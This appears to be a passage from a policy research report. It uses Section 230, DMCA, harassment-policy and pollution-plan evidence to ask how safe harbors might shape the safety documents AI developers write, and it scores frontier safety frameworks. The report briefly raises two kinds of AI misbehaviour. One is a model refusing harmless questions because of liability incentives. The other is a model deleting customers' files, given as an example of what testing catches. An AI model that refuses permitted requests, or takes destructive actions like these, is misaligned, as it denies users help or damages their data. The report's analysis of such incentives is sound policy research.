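Companies developing systems at Level 3 and above have also written broader safety documents. In 2017 NHTSA invited them to publish voluntary safety self-assessments and suggested twelve subjects to cover. These included the operational design domain, how the system detects and responds to objects, what it does when something fails, how the company tests it, and cybersecurity. A company could cover every subject without reporting any test results.

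Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) describes companies' voluntary safety self-assessments as mostly high-level narratives about their products. NHTSA does not approve or comment on them, and they do not support any permit application.

Companies kept these documents general even though no immunity depended on the wording. Besides fear of ordinary lawsuits, the reasons may include a wish to protect technical secrets and the lack of any review.

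The rules that California's DMV adopted in April 2026 require a company applying for a permit to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its vehicles are safe enough for their intended use. Companies objected that the DMV's definition was broader than the one in UL 4600, an industry standard for autonomous products, but the department rejected the objection. According to Covington, the department has substantial discretion over whether to grant a permit, so a vague safety case could keep a company's vehicles off the road.

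## Court records on Section 230 and the copyright safe harbor

Two American laws give very different legal weight to the policies online platforms publish on harmful posts. Section 230 protects platforms from most liability for users' content whether or not they have a policy. The copyright safe harbor, part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), protects them from liability for users' infringement only if they meet several conditions, including having a policy for terminating the accounts of repeat infringers. Court rulings give platforms some reason to draft their policies cautiously under both laws.

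### Why Section 230 requires no written policy

In 1995, a New York court held that Prodigy, an early online service, could be liable for defamation after an anonymous user posted on one of its message boards that the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont had committed fraud. The court treated Prodigy as the publisher of the posts it left up because it deleted some offensive posts and had said publicly that it controlled what appeared on its boards. A service that didn't moderate its boards or claim to do so would have faced less legal risk.

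Congress passed Section 230 the next year, partly in response. The law bars courts from treating a service as the publisher of its users' posts, and it also protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith.

In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court interpreted Section 230 broadly. Kenneth Zeran had sued AOL for being slow to remove hoax posts that gave out his phone number. Under older defamation law, a distributor such as a bookseller could be liable once it knew that something it sold was defamatory, and Zeran argued that the same rule applied to AOL. The court held that a distributor is a kind of publisher, so Section 230 protected AOL even after it knew about the posts. The court feared that if services could be liable after a complaint, they would remove anything that anyone complained about.

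One objection to Section 230 is that it gives a service that ignores complaints the same protection as one that handles them well. An appeals court had warned that services might do nothing, because precautions cost money. A different court, the Ninth Circuit, answered in *Barnes v. Yahoo, Inc.* (2009) that the statute's separate protection for removing material gives something extra to services that filter content. But that protection only removes a penalty for moderating, without adding one for neglecting complaints.

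### Promises that Section 230 does not cover

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, also found a limit to the immunity in *Barnes*. Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted fake Yahoo profiles of her with nude photographs and her workplace contact details, and strangers began calling and visiting her office. She wrote to Yahoo repeatedly over several months but got no answer. The day before a local news program was due to report on the case, Yahoo's director of communications phoned her. According to Barnes, the director promised to personally take her complaint to the staff who stopped such profiles, and said they would deal with it. She heard nothing more for two months, then sued.

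The court rejected the claim that Yahoo had been negligent in removing the profiles, because removing content is something publishers do. But it let Barnes pursue a claim for promissory estoppel, which allows people to enforce some promises they relied on to their detriment. Yahoo's duty under that claim came from its promise, not from its role as a publisher. The claim later survived another attempt to dismiss it, according to Proskauer's *Barnes v. Yahoo Opinion on Remand* (2009).

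The court also said that a general policy of monitoring posts isn't enough to create this kind of liability, because a promise has to be as clear and well defined as an offer to make a contract. It added that to avoid liability, a service such as Yahoo "need only disclaim any intention to be bound".

In *Estate of Bride v. YOLO Tech., Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied *Barnes* to statements a company had made to all its users. Yolo was an app that let Snapchat users, mostly teenagers, answer one another's questions anonymously. It told new users that it would ban people for inappropriate use and reveal the identity of anyone who sent harassing messages. The families of four teenagers, one of whom had died by suicide, alleged that it never did either. Yolo had about ten million active users and at most ten employees, and the court doubted that it had ever intended to do what it said.

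The court dismissed the claims that anonymity made the app defective, because they would in effect have held Yolo responsible for its users' messages. It let the misrepresentation claims continue, writing that Section 230 "does not immunize" internet companies "from breaking their promises".

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had filed a brief supporting the families on this point, welcomed the decision in *Ninth Circuit Recognizes Section 230 Not a Get-Out-of-Jail-Free Card* (2024). The law professor Eric Goldman criticized the decision in *the Ninth Circuit is a Chaos Agent*, arguing that almost any statement on a website could now get a plaintiff past Section 230, even if the suit later failed at greater expense.

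The same court soon complicated that prediction in *Doe v. Grindr*. It treated the dating app's statement that it provided a "safe and secure environment for its users" as a description of Grindr's moderation policy, which Section 230 protected. Goldman (2025), in *First Amendment Doesn’t Apply to Descriptions of Content Moderation Practices*, could not tell what the law was after the two decisions.

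The families' claims over Yolo's statements eventually failed for a different reason. Yolo had stopped defending itself, so the families asked the trial court for a default judgment. *Why the 9th Circuit Should Stop Carving Up Section 230* (Goldman, 2026) quotes the two rulings that followed. In March the judge refused the request, partly because nobody had defined terms such as "bullying" and "harassing messages". In May the judge dismissed the case, finding the statements "too vague to be enforced". The statements were also threats addressed to bullies, not to victims who might have relied on them. The judge contrasted them with a claim such as "this moisturizer is oil-free", which is true or false for every customer.

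| What the platform said | Result in court |
|---|---|
| Yahoo, to one victim: staff would take care of the fake profiles | Section 230 did not bar the claim |
| Grindr, to all users: it provided a "safe and secure environment" | Section 230 barred the claim |
| Yolo, to all users: it would unmask anyone who sent harassing messages | Section 230 did not bar the claim, but the wording was too vague to enforce |

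### Whether promising less is safer

These cases suggest that a platform is safer in court if it makes fewer or vaguer promises. If Yolo had promised victims that it would reveal, within two days, the username of anyone who sent them a death threat, a victim who reported a threat and got no answer would have had a much better case. The May ruling therefore supports the prediction that drafters benefit from vague wording when the injured person has to prove a breach. However, it is a single trial court's decision in a case where only one side argued, and the families could appeal.

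A platform can be sued even if it has promised its users nothing, because some claims don't depend on a promise. The Ninth Circuit has allowed such claims against Snapchat over a filter that displayed users' speed and allegedly encouraged teenagers to drive dangerously. It also let a woman sue a modeling website on the claim that it knew two men were using it to find victims and did not warn its members.

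A platform also gives up less by adding a disclaimer than by dropping its promise. It can keep advertising that it bans abusive users and add a sentence saying its policies create no legal obligations. The law firm Brooks Pierce drew this lesson from *Barnes* in 2009, while Proskauer warned website operators not to let employees make promises they couldn't keep. After the Yolo decision, Mondaq's *Take Another Look at Your Terms of Use and Section 230 Immunity* urged companies to review their terms. A disclaimer might defeat a claim for breach of promise but not necessarily one for misrepresentation, and the FTC can penalize deceptive statements about safety as it does those about privacy.

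This advice shows that lawyers noticed the incentive, but it doesn't show that platforms promised less. To find out whether they did, researchers could compare archived terms of use from before and after the 2009 and 2024 decisions, as Linden and colleagues did with privacy policies and the GDPR. They would also need to check how quickly platforms dealt with complaints.

Commercial pressure may work against the legal incentive. Earlier anonymous apps had become known for bullying, and Yolo added its warnings to guard against it. Yolo also depended on Snap, Snapchat's owner, which suspended the app within 48 hours of the lawsuit. A platform that made no safety promises might struggle to keep such partners.

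### Section 230 and generative AI

A chatbot developer has a weaker claim to Section 230 protection than a social network does. The law covers only information provided by someone else, and it counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. Users write the threats they post on a social network, but the developer's own model produces the words when a chatbot gives dangerous advice. The developer could argue that the user's prompt or other people's web pages supplied the substance. Courts have treated some automated recommendations as neutral tools, but in those cases users had written the recommended messages.

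In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a wrongful-death suit over a chatbot, the company sought dismissal under the First Amendment instead of Section 230, and a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. Sponsors of the RISE Act and SB 3444 proposed new protections for AI developers that would have been largely unnecessary if Section 230 clearly covered model output.

### A copyright policy that has to work in practice

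The copyright safe harbor is more like those bills because a service must meet conditions to qualify. Every service must have "adopted and reasonably implemented" a policy for terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", and must tell its subscribers about the policy. Services that host or link to material must also remove it promptly after a valid complaint from the copyright owner. The law does not require any service to search for infringement.

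The Fourth Circuit's *BMG Rights Management (US) LLC v. Cox Communications, Incorporated* (2018) tested how much a written policy is worth. Cox provided internet access to about 4.5 million subscribers, some of whom shared music illegally. Its policy set out thirteen steps:

| Complaint about a subscriber | Cox's response |
|---|---|
| 1st | None |
| 2nd to 7th | A warning by email |
| 8th and 9th | Access to a single warning page until the subscriber clicked to acknowledge it |
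| 10th and 11th | Suspension until the subscriber called a technician |
| 12th | Suspension until the subscriber spoke to a specialized technician |
| 13th | Suspension, and the first consideration of termination |

Cox counted no more than one complaint per subscriber per day and reset the count every six months. A subscriber therefore had to attract complaints on thirteen different days within six months before Cox would consider termination. Cox also limited how many complaints it would process from each copyright owner per day.

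The music publisher BMG hired Rightscorp to find infringers and send complaints. Rightscorp's messages included an offer to settle for $20 or $30, which Cox refused to pass on to subscribers. Cox had some reason to object to the demand for money, but never considered removing it and forwarding the rest. In 2011 Cox began deleting Rightscorp's messages unread, and it eventually deleted millions sent on BMG's behalf.

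Cox argued that a "repeat infringer" was someone whom courts had found liable more than once, so it had not needed to terminate anyone else's account. The court rejected this reading because Congress had wanted people who repeatedly infringed copyright to face a "realistic threat" of losing their internet access, and few of them would go to trial even once.

Cox's practice was even weaker than its policy. It once routinely reconnected subscribers after terminating them for infringement. It stopped doing so in September 2012, but from then until October 2014 it terminated only 21 subscribers, and 17 of those cases involved unpaid bills or excessive bandwidth use, according to Venable (2018). Cox had to prove that it qualified for the safe harbor, and its internal emails counted against it. The court denied Cox the protection but set aside a $25 million award and ordered a new trial on liability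 because of errors in the jury instructions.

The court did not question whether thirteen steps were too many. *Fourth Circuit Orders New Trial in BMG v. Cox Copyright Case* explains that the court wanted to leave internet providers flexibility in writing their policies, and relied on the requirement to implement them reasonably. The same approach to AI safety specifications would catch developers who broke their commitments, but not those who made only narrow ones, although copyright law does at least require the policy to provide for termination.

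### How services applied the copyright conditions

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) covers more than the companies that ended up in court. It draws on confidential surveys and interviews with 29 online services and six major copyright owners or enforcement companies. It also examines complaints from a public archive, which held more than 108 million removal requests for a six-month period in 2013.

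The statute doesn't define "repeat infringer" or "appropriate circumstances", and services interpreted them differently. Most counted complaints as strikes. One service suspended posting rights after a second complaint because its representative considered this the only safe reading of "repeat". YouTube closed accounts after three strikes, but a strike could expire if the user completed an online "copyright school" and got no more strikes for six months. Pinterest let the person complaining decide whether to request a strike.

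Some services responded to a vague legal condition by leaving a wide margin of safety rather than adopting a weak policy, as Calfee and Craswell's model predicts when losing protection would be expensive. Damages for infringement can reach $150,000 per work, while users can seldom recover much when a service wrongly removes their material. Four services complied with every removal request they received, and another described refusing a request as "betting the company".

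Much of the cost of this caution fell on users. The researchers checked two random samples of requests by hand:

| | All requests in the archive | Google Image Search only |
|---|---|---|
| Requests checked | 1,826 | 1,732 |
| Main problems | 4.2% identified the wrong material, and 28.4% raised other doubts | 70.2% raised serious doubts |
| Possible fair use (lawful copying without permission) | 7.3% | 11.6%, leaving out the most frequent sender |

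One person sent about 53% of the image requests, none of which concerned copyright. Without that sender, the share of doubtful image requests fell to 36.8%. An AI developer would have a similar reason to refuse too much if it could lose immunity by answering a dangerous question but never by refusing a harmless one.

Some services did more than the law required, for example by filtering uploads or letting trusted copyright owners remove material directly. This suggests that companies don't always limit their efforts to what a safe harbor demands. But large copyright owners had pressed for these measures, and the services were receiving more automated complaints than their staff could review. Most of the services interviewed still received few enough complaints for people to check them.

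Few services under the safe harbor published how they handled complaints, and the law doesn't require them to. One service told the researchers that publishing might make a lawsuit more likely. Others feared it would attract large numbers of automated complaints. A law that protects companies for following a policy may therefore leave outsiders with little evidence of whether they follow it, unless the law also requires publication.

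The interviews do not form a representative sample, and the researchers did not interview people whose material the services removed. Google received 99.4% of the complaints in the archive, so the error rates are weak evidence about other companies. The rates may also be too low, because the reviewers assumed a request was valid if they could no longer see the material. Google helped fund the work with a gift, but Urban and colleagues state that no funder influenced the methods or reviewed the results before publication.

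### What *Cox v. Sony* did to the reward

In a separate case, a jury ordered Cox to pay Sony and other music companies $1 billion in 2019. An appeals court threw out the amount but upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to its subscribers' infringement. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that finding on March 25, 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a provider is now liable for contributing to infringement only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. A provider is no longer liable just because it continues to provide access to a subscriber it knows is infringing.

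Sony had argued that this would leave the safe harbor with no purpose, since internet providers would need no protection from a liability they didn't face. The Court replied that the DMCA "merely creates new defenses", as Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* reports, and so does not determine who is liable in the first place. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority's rule would "eviscerate" the safe harbor. According to Haug Partners' *Internet Service Providers Need Not Face the Music for Consumer Piracy*, she was concerned that providers would escape this liability even if they made no effort to police their subscribers.

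A safe harbor is worth only as much as the liability it removes. Suppose an internet provider loses $5 million a year in fees by cutting off repeat infringers. The policy is worth keeping if the provider would otherwise expect to pay $20 million in damages, but if the Supreme Court's ruling reduces that figure to $1 million, dropping the policy would save money. The provider may still keep the policy because courts could find other grounds for liability. In *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, Perkins Coie expects most services to go on meeting the DMCA's conditions as "an additional layer of protection".

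The decision gives researchers an unusual chance to test how much the safe harbor influenced internet providers, because its value fell suddenly while its written conditions stayed the same. If providers now allow more strikes or terminate fewer subscribers, the legal reward was probably keeping their policies strict. If their policies stay the same, habit, contracts or caution may matter more. Similarly, an AI safe harbor would give developers little reason to write a demanding specification if courts decided that developers were seldom liable for what people do with their models.

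### What court records leave out

Most disputes never produce a ruling on the wording of a policy. BMG and Cox settled in 2018, before the new trial. Other disputes never reach a court. One internet provider told Urban and colleagues that it received about 12 million complaints a year from companies such as Rightscorp and systematically deleted them because it considered them invalid. A researcher who read only court opinions might think Cox was unusual in deleting Rightscorp's messages.

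The opinions that do exist often rest on unproven facts. The appeals court in *Barnes* had to assume the complaint was true, although Yahoo said it would dispute the facts. Yolo stopped defending itself before a trial could establish what its employees had done.

Judges also seldom need to know why a company worded its policy as it did. The Fourth Circuit could deny Cox the safe harbor without asking who had chosen a thirteen-step policy or what shorter versions Cox had considered. A lawsuit can expose internal emails, as this one did, but a lawyer's advice on how to word a policy usually stays confidential.

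## Field studies of compliance plans that firms write themselves

Lawsuits show little about what a written policy does day to day inside the company that wrote it. Sociologists, economists and legal scholars have studied this question through employers' harassment policies, factories' pollution plans and corporate privacy offices. They found harassment complaint procedures mostly disappointing, but factories required to write pollution plans cut their toxic releases more than other factories did.

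### How having a policy came to count as compliance

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left employers unsure how to comply. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that employers filled this gap by writing antidiscrimination policies, opening equal-opportunity offices and setting up grievance procedures, partly to show that they took the law seriously. As these measures spread, lawyers and personnel managers began to treat them as what the law required. Judges, most of whom had earlier represented large organizations or helped run them, came to share that view. Edelman called the process legal endogeneity, because the organizations that a law regulates end up shaping what it means.

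Many of these measures are symbolic, such as a policy that nobody enforces or an equal-opportunity officer with no authority over hiring. The theory predicts weak policies even without strategic drafting. A personnel manager may copy a competitor's policy in good faith, and a judge may accept it because every respectable employer has one. So if AI developers published weak safety documents under a safe harbor, a researcher couldn't assume that their lawyers had weakened them on purpose.

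The RISE Act's comparison with "industry peers" would build a similar process into the law.

### What judges did with employers' policies

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions about employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same sample to examine who won the cases. The researchers took every fiftieth opinion, in date order, from a legal database. Law students with at least 100 hours of training recorded how the judge in each case treated 45 kinds of policy, office and procedure.

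The students looked for deference, which meant that the judge used a policy as evidence against discrimination without properly examining whether it worked. It took three forms:

- The judge never considered whether the policy was adequate. In a 1984 case, an appeals court counted it against a dismissed hospital worker that he had not filed a grievance, although the personnel director had told him that filing one would be "useless".
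- The judge called the policy adequate but described facts that showed otherwise.
- The judge admitted that the policy was defective and relied on it anyway. In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), the employer's harassment policy required a woman to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the man she accused. She lost, and the court wrote that "any reasonable policy will do".

Other judges did examine policies. A power company said it had denied a woman a promotion because of its rule against hiring relatives, but the court found that the company had often ignored the rule for men whose wives worked there. The promotion also would not have broken the rule.

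Judges deferred to employers' policies more often over time. District judges deferred to at least one policy in 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, and in more than 35% by 1999. In the appeals courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. These are shares of all opinions, so part of the rise may reflect the growing number of employers with a policy to cite.

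A policy that the judge had not examined helped the employer almost as much as one the judge had examined and approved. Krieger and colleagues estimate that a worker who would otherwise have a 43% chance of winning at least something, the sample average, has about a 20% chance if the judge defers to one policy without examining it, and about a 19% chance if the judge examines one policy and finds it adequate. Judges deferred to nearly twice as many policies as they examined and approved.

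Judges may have decided for the employer first and cited the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues accept that written opinions can't rule this out, but they doubt it explains the whole pattern. The link between deference and employer victories persisted when they compared opinions by the same judge, and was strongest among liberal judges, who were otherwise friendlier to workers. It is also possible that many of the employers had not discriminated. The students recorded whether the judge had examined a policy, but not whether it worked.

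For AI developers, the main implication is that a statute requiring a "reasonable" safety protocol will have little effect if the judges who decide whether a protocol is good enough seldom look beyond the document itself.

### A legal defense for employers with complaint procedures

In 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers a formal legal reward for having harassment policies, in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth*. Under these rulings, an employer is generally responsible when a supervisor harasses a worker. But if the supervisor has not fired, demoted or similarly penalized the worker, the employer can raise an affirmative defense. It must prove that it took reasonable care to prevent and promptly correct harassment, and that the worker unreasonably failed to use the opportunities it provided to avoid or stop the harassment. Employers usually prove the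 first part by showing that they had a complaint procedure, and the second by showing that the worker didn't use it.

Not every policy would satisfy the Court. Boca Raton lost because it had never given its policy to its lifeguards or assured them that they could bypass a harassing supervisor. Two years later, the employer in *Leopold* won even though its policy also did not let workers bypass the supervisor.

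By 1998, 95% of companies already had grievance procedures, so the defense can't explain why most of them adopted one. This order of events fits Edelman's theory that employers settle on a practice and courts then accept it. The study of court opinions also fits the theory. Judges were more likely to defer in cases about intentional discrimination than in cases about a hostile workplace, where the Supreme Court had expressly made complaint policies relevant.

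A policy that defines harassment broadly may also cover only the worst cases in practice if workers are reluctant to complain. Marshall found in *Idle Rights* that women expected their supervisors to be skeptical and so reported only the most serious or troubling conduct. Similarly, an AI company that promises in writing to investigate every safety concern could hear about only the most serious ones if its engineers expected managers to be dismissive.

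### Cosmetic compliance

Several areas of American law, including harassment, environmental, securities and health care law, reduce an organization's liability if it has an "effective" compliance program. Krawiec argues in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* that these rules rest on the assumption that such programs reduce misconduct, and that little evidence supports it.

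The argument is that a court can easily confirm that a company has a code of conduct, a training course and a hotline, but has trouble determining whether they work, especially after something has gone wrong. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore copy the visible parts of a good program and reduce its liability without changing its conduct. Sometimes the whole company gains from misconduct because penalties are low or detection is unlikely. In other cases, managers take the benefits and leave most of the losses to shareholders.

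Krawiec also argues that because the law treats organizations without a compliance program harshly, even a company with good incentives and a sound culture has to buy the usual program features to protect itself. Krawiec cites an estimate that American companies were spending $200 million to $300 million a year on diversity training, with mixed results.

Two AI developers could publish identically worded frameworks that create a safety committee to "review" every release, even if one company's committee can stop a release and the other's receives a slide presentation after the decision. A court would need testimony or internal records to tell the two committees apart.

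Federal sentencing rules made this harder to detect. Under the rules in force when Krawiec wrote, a program's failure to prevent an offense did not by itself show that the program was ineffective. This is fair to careful companies, since no program prevents every offense, but it makes the most obvious sign of failure inconclusive.

Krawiec grants that most managers are probably committed to preventing violations, and that other cooperative forms of regulation may work better. But Krawiec objects to reducing companies' liability because of programs whose effects nobody has established.

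### Whether complaint procedures reduced harassment

Surveys of federal employees provide some early evidence. In 1980 harassment training and complaint procedures were almost unknown in the federal workforce. By 1987 three-quarters of employees had completed training, and by 1994 four-fifths knew how to file a grievance. The share of women who said they had been harassed in the previous two years was 42% in 1980, 42% in 1987 and 44% in 1994. The surveys asked about six specific kinds of conduct, so growing awareness of the word "harassment" is less likely to have hidden an improvement. But they had no comparison group, so harassment might have risen without the programs.

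*The promise and peril of sexual harassment programs* (Dobbin and Kalev, 2019) followed 805 private employers from 1971 to 2002. Because harassment is hard to measure and often drives women to quit, Dobbin and Kalev used the share of women in management as an indirect measure. That share should have risen after an employer introduced a program that reduced harassment. They compared each workplace with itself over time and accounted for its other personnel policies and the local labor market.

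| Program | All workplaces | Fewest women managers (under 6.7%) | Most women managers (over 37.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grievance procedure | Fewer Asian-American women in management | Fewer Black, Hispanic and Asian-American women | More Hispanic women |
| Training for managers | More white, Black and Asian-American women | About 16% more white women | 14% to 16% more Black, Hispanic and Asian-American women |
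| Training for all employees | Fewer white women | No improvement | Fewer white women |

Grievance procedures therefore did the most damage where men held nearly all the management jobs. Dobbin and Kalev connect this to earlier research. In one survey, 66% of federal workers who had complained reported retaliation, and other studies found that employers rarely moved or dismissed the harasser.

Training for managers was the clearest success. It taught them to recognize early signs of harassment and intervene, whereas training for employees usually listed forbidden acts and treated them as potential offenders. But training managers did not improve the results of grievance procedures at the same workplace. Dobbin has since suggested that employers try other ways of handling complaints, such as an ombuds office.

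The share of women in management is an imperfect measure because it also depends on hiring and promotion. An employer might also introduce a grievance procedure after a scandal, then lose women because of the scandal. The study also tested only whether employers had a procedure, not how they had worded it or whether they wanted legal protection. It shows that a widely accepted compliance measure can fail, and do harm, while courts treat it as evidence of care, but not that the legal reward made the procedures worse.

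### Pollution plans that factories wrote themselves

State pollution laws provide the best evidence that self-written plans can work. Beginning around 1990, fourteen states required factories to review how they used toxic chemicals and to write their own goals and procedures for reducing risk. Coglianese and Lazer later analyzed this approach as management-based regulation. In Massachusetts, a state-certified planner had to approve the plan, but the factory did not have to carry it out.

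Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared about 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without laws requiring them to write plans. Plants that had to write plans cut their toxic releases by more than the others and were more likely to change their production to create less waste. Reviewers usually estimate that the additional reduction was about 30% and lasted about six years.

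Planning might cause this by revealing losses that are profitable to fix. In an invented example, a furniture factory has always bought solvent in bulk and paid a contractor to remove the waste. To write the factory's plan, an engineer has to record how much solvent each workshop uses, and discovers that one of them loses a third of its supply to a leak. Fixing the leak saves money on both purchases and disposal, so the factory does it without any order from the state. The effect might have faded because plants find the cheapest improvements first, or because plants elsewhere caught up.

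A separate study, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, examines state programs together with the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990. It also reports strong evidence that such programs can affect pollution, and finds that the federal act had a significant effect.

Both studies depend on figures that the factories reported about themselves. A working-paper version of the second study warns that a program can raise or lower reported releases depending on how well regulators can verify them. A planning law could make a factory's figures more accurate, which might increase reported pollution and hide some of the law's benefit. It could also encourage a factory to use slightly less of a chemical to fall below the reporting threshold, and its remaining releases would then disappear from the data.

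The evidence on food-safety plans is less conclusive. In the late 1990s, federal rules began requiring American meat and poultry plants to identify hazards in their own processes and write plans to control them. *Salmonella* contamination then fell in several kinds of meat. But the same rules set limits on *Salmonella*, and government inspectors tested for it, so the plans may not have caused most of the decline.

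Neither type of plan gave the firm that wrote it immunity from injury suits. The results therefore support a duty to write a safety plan, as in California's SB 53, more directly than they support a safe harbor like SB 3444.

### Privacy officers and open-ended duties

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan found that vague law can have good effects inside companies. They first interviewed American chief privacy officers, the executives responsible for how a company handles personal data. Their paper *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* presented the results as the first study of corporate privacy management in fifteen years. They then extended the work to Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. *The Modern Privacy Function*, their own summary, reports almost 100 interviews in total. They told the privacy scholar Daniel Solove that they had also spoken to regulators and to engineers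 at the same companies.

Companies had the strongest privacy management in the United States and Germany, where regulation was comparatively ambiguous. In France and Spain, where the rules were more specific, companies focused on compliance procedures instead of building privacy into their work. Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Ground* develops the comparison at book length.

An exact rule can limit a privacy officer's influence. If the law requires a consent box on a website, the officer has no more to do once the company adds it. When the law forbids "unfair" practices, as American law does, a company can't be sure in advance that the FTC won't object to a new product, so executives have a reason to invite the officer to design meetings. American companies also had to notify customers of data breaches, which made some failures public and expensive.

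This seems to contradict Edelman, who also studied firms facing ambiguous law but found empty policies. The disagreement may come partly from whom the researchers studied. Bamberger and Mulligan chose American privacy officers whom their peers considered leaders, so they were likely to find good practice. The officers also had reason to describe their role as important, and the interviews did not measure what happened to customers' data. Edelman's sample of court opinions was more representative, but it included only employers whom workers had sued.

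Other differences between the countries could also explain the results. German law, for instance, required many companies to appoint a data protection officer with some independence from management. The European interviews predate the GDPR, which Europe was still debating when *Privacy in Europe* went to press.

Even if the finding is right, it concerns vague duties, not vague specifications. An open-ended duty leaves a company at risk whatever its own documents promise, so the company has to keep asking whether its conduct is acceptable. When a safe harbor instead protects companies for following a specification, vague wording makes the condition easy to meet, so the company can stop worrying. A law like SB 3444 would have removed the uncertainty that seems to have given privacy officers their influence.

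The interviews give a reason not to score a specification by precision alone. An AI developer could promise to run an exact list of tests and also to investigate any other sign of catastrophic risk. The second promise is vague, but it could give a safety team the authority to delay a release when an unlisted danger appears.

### What might explain the difference

*Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019) discusses Edelman's work and raises the question of when symbolic measures might be effective. The three bodies of research differ in at least four ways that could matter.

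| | Pollution plans | Harassment procedures | US privacy programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | Varied by state | A judge, after a lawsuit | The FTC, if it investigated |
| Separate measure of results | Yearly reports of toxic releases | Occasional surveys | Public notices of data breaches |
| Savings from planning | Sometimes, on materials and disposal | Fewer resignations, but hard to observe | Few |
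| Legal protection for the document | None | Part of a defense | Generally none |

Outside review helps only if the reviewer looks at more than the document. The judges Edelman studied had the power to examine employers' policies but often did not. An auditor under Illinois's SB 315 will see a developer's unredacted records every year, which is closer to what a court would need to tell the two safety committees apart.

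Separate measurement may be the hardest condition for AI developers to satisfy. A factory's pollution changes from year to year, so a bad plan has visible consequences. The disasters that frontier safety frameworks address are rare, so a developer with a useless framework could go a decade without a disaster. Regulators would have to rely on substitutes such as near misses, outside tests of the model and reports of smaller incidents.

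Some planning in AI development can also pay for itself. A test that catches a model deleting customers' files protects sales as well as safety. Testing whether a model could help someone make biological weapons has no similar commercial benefit, since few customers would notice if it weren't done. Developers might therefore write good plans for reliability but weak ones for catastrophic risk, even under the same law.

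The worst results came from the only setting in the table where the document itself earned legal protection. That fits the concern about safe harbors, but the settings also differ in every other row, and harassment may be harder than solvent waste to prevent with a written plan. Utah's chatbot law could provide a cleaner test. Researchers could compare companies' safety procedures before and after they file a policy to obtain the defense, and compare those companies with similar ones that don't file.

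## How frontier AI safety frameworks have been drafted and revised

No developer has written a frontier safety framework in exchange for immunity, so researchers can use the frameworks as a baseline for how developers word and revise their promises without that incentive. Companies have revised the frameworks often since 2023, and several revisions resemble those the theory predicts under a safe harbor.

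### What the scoring studies measure

Stelling and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, scoring the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs that process, with each of the four areas counting for a quarter of the total. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One researcher initially scored the first three areas and another scored governance, then two more checked the scores for consistency.

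Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, came third with 24%, but SaferAI had helped write its framework. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve companies had published on each criterion would score 54%, so most developers could have promised much more by copying existing commitments. However, companies outside the five leading laboratories had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Stelling and colleagues suggest that these companies may find ambitious documents easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. For example, a company that is unlikely to build a dangerous model can promise to halt work on one with little expectation of having to do so.

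| What a framework could contain | Scores of the twelve companies |
|---|---|
| A process for finding kinds of risk not already on the list | 0% for nine companies, at most 10% for the others |
| A numerical target for safeguards against misuse | None above 10% |
| Measures against losing control of a model | Median of 6% |
| An executive in charge of risk | Median of 0% |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0% for all |
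| A procedure for deciding whether to develop or release a model | 50% or more for ten companies |

The companies did best on procedure, although explaining who decides on a release doesn't settle what test result would prevent one.

The scores reflect several weaknesses at once. Vague wording lowers them directly, because "we may consider" gets fewer points than "we will". Narrow scope lowers them less, through criteria on which risks a company covers and how it justifies leaving others out. Weak substance barely affects them. A company also loses points for having no risk executive, which is a different kind of gap, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that the rest of the document is vague.

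OpenAI's framework sets one of the few numerical thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches it by producing an improvement as large as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. The threshold earns credit for its precision, but a model could triple the pace of progress without reaching it, and the scoring doesn't account for whether the threshold would come too late.

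The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) relies more on expert judgment. Seven reviewers graded nine companies using evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. They could weight the evidence as they chose, and the institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published only their combined grades. For their safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each received a D- without having published a framework, so the grades reflect more than the wording of the frameworks.

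The Future of Life Institute concluded that the frameworks "have weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-making authority. But it found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. This is some evidence that legal duties lead developers to publish fuller frameworks, though the institute's index has no comparison group.

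### Wider coverage and looser wording

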